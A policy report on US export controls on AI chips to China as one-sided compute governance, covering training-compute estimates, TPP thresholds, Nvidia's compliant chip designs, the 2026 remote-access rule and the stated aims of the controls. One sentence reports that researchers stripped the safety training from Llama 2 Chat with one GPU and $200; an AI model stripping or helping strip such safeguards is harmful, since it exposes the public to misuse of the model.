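# US export controls on AI chips as one-sided compute governance: effects on China, reciprocity and verification

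## Why governments try to govern AI through chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to train and run the most capable AI systems. It does this through export controls, which are national rules that require a government licence before listed goods go to listed places or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls are a form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting processing power (compute). Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would limit compute for every party, whereas the US controls limit it for one side, which never agreed to them, and give neither government a way to check on the other.

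### What a training run takes

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers designed to draw images and researchers began using for AI around 2010. In this report, an advanced AI chip is one whose performance puts it under the US controls.

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In a training run, the developer passes text through the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a finished set of weights, which is an ordinary computer file.

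The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes, in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that researchers still use. Each token involves every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, or 4. Hence:

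training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate leaves out some computation, mainly the "attention" step, in which the model relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that this step typically takes less than 10% of the total compute for the models it covers. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies that the count should include only those active parameters.

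For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, but in practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of the peak, a thousand H100s do about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, and the training run takes roughly 15 million seconds, or 175 days. Ten thousand chips at the same utilisation would need two and a half weeks.

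Developers pay for all this because it has worked. Kaplan's group found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by some 11%. The pattern held across many orders of magnitude, which allowed developers to predict the gain from a larger run before paying for it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) caution in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that it is a poor guide to when a model will acquire a particular skill. By their account, the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference with larger budgets.

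### Four properties that make compute governable

An input to AI can be important but impossible to regulate. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is suited to regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They compare it on each of these properties with the other inputs to AI, namely data, algorithms and skilled people.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and large data centres can cover several football fields and need permits and grid connections. An operator could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, at a cost. A satellite photograph of a data centre also doesn't show whether anyone is training an AI model there.

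Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object whose holder can keep others from using it. While one user occupies its capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. Algorithms are harder to restrict once they are public. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, but failed.

Their claim that compute is quantifiable holds better for chips than for training runs. Chips are easy to count and their speeds are on the data sheet, whereas talent is much harder to measure. But it is harder to determine how much compute a particular training run used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines laws that rely on such figures. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (the model in the example above would fall just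 short), and a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, also set a reporting threshold. In both cases, regulators relied on developers' own reports and had no independent technical means of checking them.

The concentration of the supply chain is probably the property that has mattered most for export controls. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips in data centres, and its smaller rivals AMD and Intel are also American. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, and Samsung in South Korea is the main alternative. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply other essential tools. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds them data. Only a handful of companies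 make it, including SK Hynix and Samsung. Many of the finished chips go to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out access to them.

The market shares that Sastry's group cites are dated (TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020), but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the chip supply chain as extremely concentrated. Nearly every company in it sits in the United States or in a place with close ties to Washington, so one government can attempt such a restriction largely on its own authority. A rule aimed at data-centre AI chips also leaves almost all computing unaffected, because in 2022 these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

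### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government can use these properties. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and on what scale. A government might require cloud companies to report very large jobs, or keep a registry of every sale and resale of AI chips. The second is allocation, which means changing who gets compute. A government might subsidise computing time for universities, or it might keep chips from a rival, which the paper calls "negative redistribution". The third is enforcement, which means being able to prevent or punish a breach of the rules. For instance, a cloud company could cut off a customer who skips a required audit, or a chip could carry a digital licence that lapses unless a regulator renews it. The paper calls enforcement through hardware highly speculative.

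These uses overlap and depend on one another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) separates the means of tracing compute from the legal authority to restrict it. Tracing does not itself restrict anyone, but it gives regulators the evidence they need before acting. Without it, they have to enforce restrictions using paperwork and guesses.

US export controls mainly determine who can get AI chips and do little to track them afterwards. BIS decides before a shipment whether a chip may go to a given buyer. It learns something from licence applications, but once the chip has arrived, BIS receives no routine reports on where it is or what it is computing. This helps to explain why the controls are so broad. Sastry's group points out that because governments cannot reliably monitor what a buyer does with a chip, they deny chips to whole countries and organisations, including harmless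 researchers.

According to Ansari, such a control works only if the authorities can check the user after the sale, detect diversion (moving a controlled chip to an unlicensed place or user), and stop the restricted party from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. He concludes that the controls themselves currently provide none of these abilities.

A BIS rule of November 2026 narrows the gap somewhat. It covers remote access, the renting of chips that stay in a data centre in another country. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It now expects exporters to hold records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Those checks cover who the customer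 is and who owns it, so BIS would not learn from them what the customer is training.

### One-sided controls and reciprocal limits

A one-sided control is a limit that one state, alone or with allies, imposes on another without its consent. A reciprocal limit is one that each party accepts in return for the other's acceptance. Verification is how the parties check that everyone is keeping to an agreed limit.

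The American chip controls are one-sided. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by a critic of the policy, traces how they became so. In its account, interest in compute as a control point grew among people worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and American policy thinking narrowed that concern to China in 2021 and 2022. This is an opponent's reading of other people's motives, but the change of target matters because the arguments for why compute is governable apply to any country's chips and don't determine whose chips should be limited.

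Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches a possible reciprocal limit. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move their large clusters into monitored data centres and open these to international checks. The bargain depends on the checks because a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind, so it will hold back for long only if it can see that its rivals are doing the same.

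Under one-sided export controls, neither country has to prove compliance to the other. China has made no commitment, and the United States owes China no information about American data centres. Washington instead has to catch smugglers and front companies, which have every reason to hide. A state that valued an agreement it had joined would have some reason to accept inspections, at least up to the point where they exposed military or commercial secrets. The skills that make export controls effective are therefore only partly useful for verifying an agreement.

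The idea of basing an AI agreement on chips comes from arms control. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, quoted by Sastry's group, argued that AI is harder to limit than nuclear weapons because weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas AI is essentially conceptual. But inspectors can count the chips that AI runs on. Knowing how many chips a rival has may also be useful without a treaty. In the Cold War, mistaken American estimates of the Soviet missile force created political pressure for a larger American one, and wrong guesses about a rival's data centres could plausibly create similar pressure.

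### Where the lever weakens

Compute is only a proxy for what an AI system can do, and some critics suspect that officials favour it because it is convenient. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-centred policy persists because it suits how export-control agencies already work, which is to write rules as thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments and audit them through infrastructure. This may well be true of the agencies, and it is a reason to ask whether the easiest input to license is also the one that decides the outcome, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

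Better algorithms are the most serious difficulty, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year. At the low end, a developer could match the example model a year later with about 58 days on the same thousand H100s, and after three years with less than a week. At the high end, three days would be enough after one year. A shortage of chips does not reliably slow algorithmic progress either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on compute would slow this progress dramatically. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is out of date, citing the strong, cheap models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but accepts that the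 controls seem to limit Chinese firms' computing resources.

Defenders of compute governance answer that more efficient algorithms help everyone. A developer with ten times the chips can use the same algorithms and stay ahead, so according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it is probably enough to govern the moving frontier. This argument works if a government wants to keep a rival behind, as long as extra compute keeps producing better systems. It fails if the government wants to stop anyone from building a system above a fixed level of danger, because the compute required will keep falling and small, unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough to build one.

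Chip controls also do little to control a model that already exists. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few are enough to run a copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Changing a model also takes little computing power or money. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

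The last difficulty is that developers now use more compute after the main training run. The formula above covers only a model's first, general training, but many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and the developer rewards the good ones. Each token of those attempts takes about 10 FLOP per parameter instead of 6 if the developer trains on it once, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Reasoning models also give better answers when they run for longer, which uses more compute every time somebody uses them. A legal threshold that counts only training FLOP misses the compute used to run models, but a limit on chips still restricts it, because running a model for millions of users, or for very long on hard problems, takes large numbers of the same chips.

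## How the US rules work, from October 2022 to November 2026

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its authority over chip exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, BIS can keep a list of controlled goods, require licences for them and change the rules without first publishing a draft for comment. It has issued most of the chip rules as "interim final rules", which bind companies while the public is still commenting. BIS (2023) later defended the speed of the first one, arguing that with six months' notice, Chinese buyers could have stocked up on chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. Most of the later rules close gaps that companies had found in earlier ones.

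### Lists, licences and foreign-made chips

BIS's control list gives every type of controlled good a number. AI chips fall under 3A090, and the servers and other computers that contain them fall under 4A090. A company that wants to sell a chip abroad compares the chip's specifications with the thresholds in 3A090. If the chip meets them, the company checks whether exports to that destination require a licence. BIS regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

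A licence requirement is not necessarily a ban, because much depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS rejects nearly all of them. Under case-by-case review, an application may succeed, and under a presumption of approval, it usually does. An administration can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

China is in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo that also includes Russia and Iran. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and applies the same AI chip rules to Macau as to the D:5 countries. This report calls Macau and the D:5 countries "the restricted countries".

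Some controls depend on what the seller knows about the buyer or the use. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS can also tell a company that a specific product needs a licence, even if the product falls below the published thresholds.

Many of Nvidia's chips go straight from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to data centres elsewhere in Asia, so these powers would achieve little if they covered only goods that leave American ports. BIS reaches these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a good made abroad if the good is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Factories that make advanced chips all use American tools, so the rule covers a chip from a British or Chinese designer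 as well as one from Nvidia. The version for AI chips applies whatever the destination. BIS kept this feature when it rewrote its rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The 2022 thresholds and the chips designed to fit them

On 7 October 2022 BIS created the two entries and required a licence to send the chips and computers to China. It also restricted sales of tools for making advanced chips and the help that Americans could give to Chinese chip factories.

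A chip fell under 3A090 if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800, and if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data exchange condition was meant to single out chips for large clusters. Developers split a big training run across thousands of chips that constantly pass intermediate results to one another, so chips with slow connections spend more time waiting.

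Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip before the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a speed score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it only just needed a licence. In November 2022 Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, which computes as fast as the A100 but has connections of 400 gigabytes a second. It then offered them the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The H800's speed score was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it without a licence because its connections ran at less than 600 gigabytes a second.

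### Total Processing Performance and the H20

BIS removed the condition on connections in October 2023, which brought both Chinese versions under control. It also renamed the speed score Total Processing Performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832.

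A limit on speed per chip has an obvious weakness, which is that a manufacturer can sell a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Under the 2023 thresholds, a data-centre chip is controlled if it has any of the following:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
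- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

Nvidia responded with the H20, which it made by disabling much of the H100's processor.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

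The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP is above 1,600, a density of 3.2 would have brought it under control, but its chip area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9. Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip to stay below these limits.

The H20 does arithmetic at only 15% of the H100's speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. It is much better at running a trained model. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and the 2023 thresholds did not count memory.

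### Third countries and foreign subsidiaries

The October 2023 rule also addressed chips that a Chinese company might buy through a subsidiary or reseller in another country. BIS extended the licence requirement to a wider group of countries, about 40 in all by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). It presumed approval for most buyers in countries outside the restricted group. For a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country, it required a licence anywhere in the world and presumed denial. BIS addressed Chinese subsidiaries abroad again in guidance in mid-2026.

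The Entity List instead names companies and organisations that sellers may not ship to without a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended the licence requirement to firms at least half owned by listed companies, which would have covered many subsidiaries that the list doesn't name. Less than two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the extension until 9 November 2026, and it may prolong the suspension.

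### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still try to build their own, which required high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024 BIS added this memory to the control list as 3A090.c (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The two leading producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so the control relies on the foreign direct product rule. The control covers memory sold separately, while memory already inside a finished AI chip follows the rules for that chip, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with 96 gigabytes of it.

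A Chinese designer could also have its chips made at an advanced factory (foundry) abroad, perhaps under another company's name. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and chip packagers must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer.

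The same week, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its most ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, and gave most other countries an allocation of computing power. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the agency measured these allocations in TPP and would count exports against them. Data-centre companies that met strict security standards could apply for their own allocations. Small buyers were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The framework also controlled exports of model weights for the first time, but only the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

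The framework would have limited how much computing power could build up in countries where Chinese companies might rent or divert it. It also set limits on how many American chips friendly countries could have, and their governments and the industry protested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS promised a replacement, which arrived 18 months later.

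### From the H20 ban to licensed H200 sales

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, so it covered what the 2023 thresholds had missed. BIS did this without amending the thresholds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

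The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the permitted sales to China. The legal basis for this agreement was doubtful because the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

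In January 2026 the administration opened a route for much faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the government had banned nine months earlier.

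The exporter must meet further conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States. For every 1,000 H200s that American customers receive, Nvidia may apply to send up to 500 to China and Macau.

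An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications before it leaves, but it may test a sample rather than every chip. It must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

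The new route is open only to exports from the United States, so chips from Taiwan must enter the country before they go on to China. Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the US government raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, describes the result as a 25% cut for the US government. The administration avoided taxing an export by charging the chips when they entered the country.

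BIS did not extend the easier treatment to re-exports from other countries or to Chinese companies' operations abroad, for which it kept the presumption of denial. A Chinese company could therefore hope to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Malaysia had almost no chance of a licence to buy them, although it could rent them from somebody else.

### The remote-access rule

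On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a 132-page interim final rule. Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. The threshold is access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

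A data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence for such business if the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in a restricted country. This applies to a facility in Norway or Japan as well as to one in Malaysia. The threshold also applies across "linked data centres", which share work or replicate data over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among several connected buildings.

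If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this holds even if the chips never move and the operator took no part in the original export. Operators also have to check which clients their customers serve, because chips rented to a Singaporean company count towards the threshold if the company uses them to train a model for a Chinese client, or merely provides models to one.

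If a data centre will not or cannot give the seller enough information about how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A foreign-made product with only a small share of American parts normally falls outside US export law, but BIS does not apply that exemption here, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by putting Nvidia chips into foreign servers.

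BIS reviews applications case by case, so it may still allow a Chinese company to rent a large cluster. Smaller rentals need no licence under section 744.24, and neither do "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these less of a security threat. The rule also does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. National Law Review identifies a larger omission, which is that the rule does not by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never left the country.

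A separate provision requires a licence to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. The rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For foundries, BIS reduced the number of ways to show that a chip is not controlled. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

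The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to companies from restricted countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An application still under review on that date is not enough. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) wrongly reported that the rule itself would take effect in 90 days. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly applied the 90 days to pending chip sales and placed the data centres in the embargoed countries themselves.

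Lawyers also dispute how much of this is new. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company. Many operators had relied on its earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export, and Morrison Foerster calls the new reading contestable. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it had none. A court might therefore have to decide whether BIS can regulate remote access.

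### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence under section 744.24. For B200s, the limit is 333. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small buyers was more than twice as large, but it applied to purchases over a year.

To find out how much training this allows, divide TPP by the bit length. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. If the chips reach 40% of their peak, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so:

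3 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These chips would take about 230 days to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which requires 6 × 10^24 FLOP. In a year they could perform roughly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A developer that can do most of the computation with 8-bit numbers could perform up to twice as many operations in the same time.

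The threshold slows the training of a large model on rented chips without a licence but doesn't prevent it, because it limits the rate of computing, not the total, and a customer may keep the chips for as long as it likes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator has to add up the computing power it rents to unrelated Chinese customers. If it doesn't have to, ten such customers could each rent 700 H100s from the same data centre. A company could also rent from several operators whose data centres aren't linked, though it would struggle to use all the chips for one training run.

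### The part played by allies

The controls are one-sided in relation to China, but the Netherlands and Japan joined the US in 2023, after months of American lobbying. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. From September 2023 it also required licences for the more advanced of ASML's previous-generation machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older models. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Neither government names China in its rules, but both can refuse licences for sales to China. When BIS extended its controls on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had their own controls.

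These allied measures mostly concern chipmaking machines. To control AI chips and their memory, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which binds companies in Taiwan and South Korea whether or not their governments have equivalent laws. Taiwan has added some restrictions, and since June 2025 its companies have needed a permit to supply Huawei or SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

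BIS has warned that countries through which chips might reach China could face import restrictions or tighter export controls if they tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such reporting could help BIS, but it does not bind China or the United States.

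No rule in the series caps the compute that an American company may use to train a model. The Diffusion Rule came closest to affecting American developers directly, but its control on model weights would have restricted where they could send a finished model, not how large a model they could train. The 50% cap of January 2026 limits H200 sales to China as a share of American purchases, which no provision limits. If American customers buy more H200s, Nvidia may apply to sell more to China.

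## What the controls are for: competition, military power or safety

American officials have defended the chip controls as a way to preserve a technological lead, to hold back the Chinese military and to keep dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. A single restriction can serve all of these aims, but whom a government should restrict and when it can stop depend on the aim. A government seeking a lead restricts its rivals and leaves its own companies free, while one worried about a rival's armed forces focuses on military buyers. Safety can mean preventing misuse, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen, or preventing a disaster caused by a system that its own developers cannot control. Such a loss of control could happen in California as easily as in Beijing, so fear of it is a reason to limit American developers too.

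The law behind the controls makes the motives hard to tell apart. Under the Export Control Reform Act, national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) points out. When BIS justifies a rule on national security grounds, it may therefore be concerned about Chinese weapons, American leadership or both.

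### Military reasons and a lead without a limit

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, and that this no longer suited the times. In advanced logic and memory chips, the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that the export controls on Russia had shown that such measures could degrade an adversary's forces over time. Sullivan had military reasons for wanting a lead, but the goal of making it as large as possible has no obvious limit, and a government pursuing that goal doesn't need to show that a particular chip would end up in a weapon.

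The October 2022 rule gave narrower reasons. BIS said it wanted to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling. It expected them to use AI to speed up decisions, planning and logistics; to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare; and to monitor and track citizens without regard for human rights. BIS also mentioned weapons of mass destruction, meaning the Chinese state's own arsenal.

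When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the thresholds in October 2023, it still justified the controls on military grounds. It described their purpose as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

These reasons concern military and intelligence uses, but the rules cover every buyer in China. Officials justified this breadth by citing "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, said the policy created a substantial risk that advanced chips would reach military users, according to RCR Wireless News' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024). If BIS cannot see what happens to a chip after delivery, refusing all Chinese buyers is a reasonable response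 to that risk, but a government that wanted to hold back the Chinese AI industry as a whole would do the same.

By December 2024, when BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, officials were more open about that wider aim. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the strategy was to constrain China's ability to "indigenize" threatening technologies, or learn to make them at home. Squire Patton Boggs summarised the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. In the same announcement, BIS also cited new dangers, saying advanced models could help develop cyber or chemical weapons.

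### Misuse in the January 2025 rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contains the fullest official case for treating advanced AI as dangerous in itself. Drawing on assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security, BIS wrote that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting help that would let non-experts produce weapons at low cost. It also listed offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance as risks. In 2022, BIS had worried about what a foreign military would do with AI, but in this example anyone with access to the model could make the weapons.

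BIS also quoted an October 2024 presidential memorandum, which warned that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. This is close to the concern about accidents and loss of control, though BIS did not base any provision on it.

Concern about misuse, however, did shape the rule. Its control on unpublished weights covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about 17 times the compute of the 100-billion-parameter example used earlier. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025) explains that exporting such weights would have required a licence for every destination. BIS would have denied licences by default, except for exports to the United States' 18 closest allies and partners.

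BIS also limited how many chips companies could place abroad. It reasoned that sending advanced models, or the means to make them, to any other country raised the risk of theft, even if the user was trustworthy and the country was an ally. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the broadest authorisation for data-centre companies, which required a company to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

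This rule is the best evidence for reading the controls as a safety policy, because it reached friendly countries, treated the finished model as a hazard and required protection against theft. But BIS also found that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and it designed the authorisations partly to let them do so. The weight control also did not stop anyone from training a model above 10^26 operations or publishing it. Weights posted online fell outside the control, even though a would-be weapon-maker could download them.

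### Leadership under Trump

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It also calls for measures against misuse, including screening of synthetic DNA orders and government evaluation of frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. It does not make chip exports depend on the results of either.

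The January 2026 rule, which opened the way for H200 sales, is mostly about leadership. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. It intended the conditions on sales to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities would not exceed US capabilities or supply capacity. Under this relative standard, China could have any amount of computing power as long as the United States had more. The preamble does not discuss biological or cyber misuse. Exporters must still certify that the sale would not breach the existing controls on military users, so the rule keeps some of the older purpose of limiting military use.

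In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again addressed the training of advanced models, saying the remote-access rule would undermine the ability of companies from the restricted countries to train them on American chips. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for it.) The limit on unlicensed rentals fits that aim, because a company using the full 12 million TPP would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at the utilisation assumed earlier. BIS cited the threat to national security, but the restriction applies whether or not the model has a military use.

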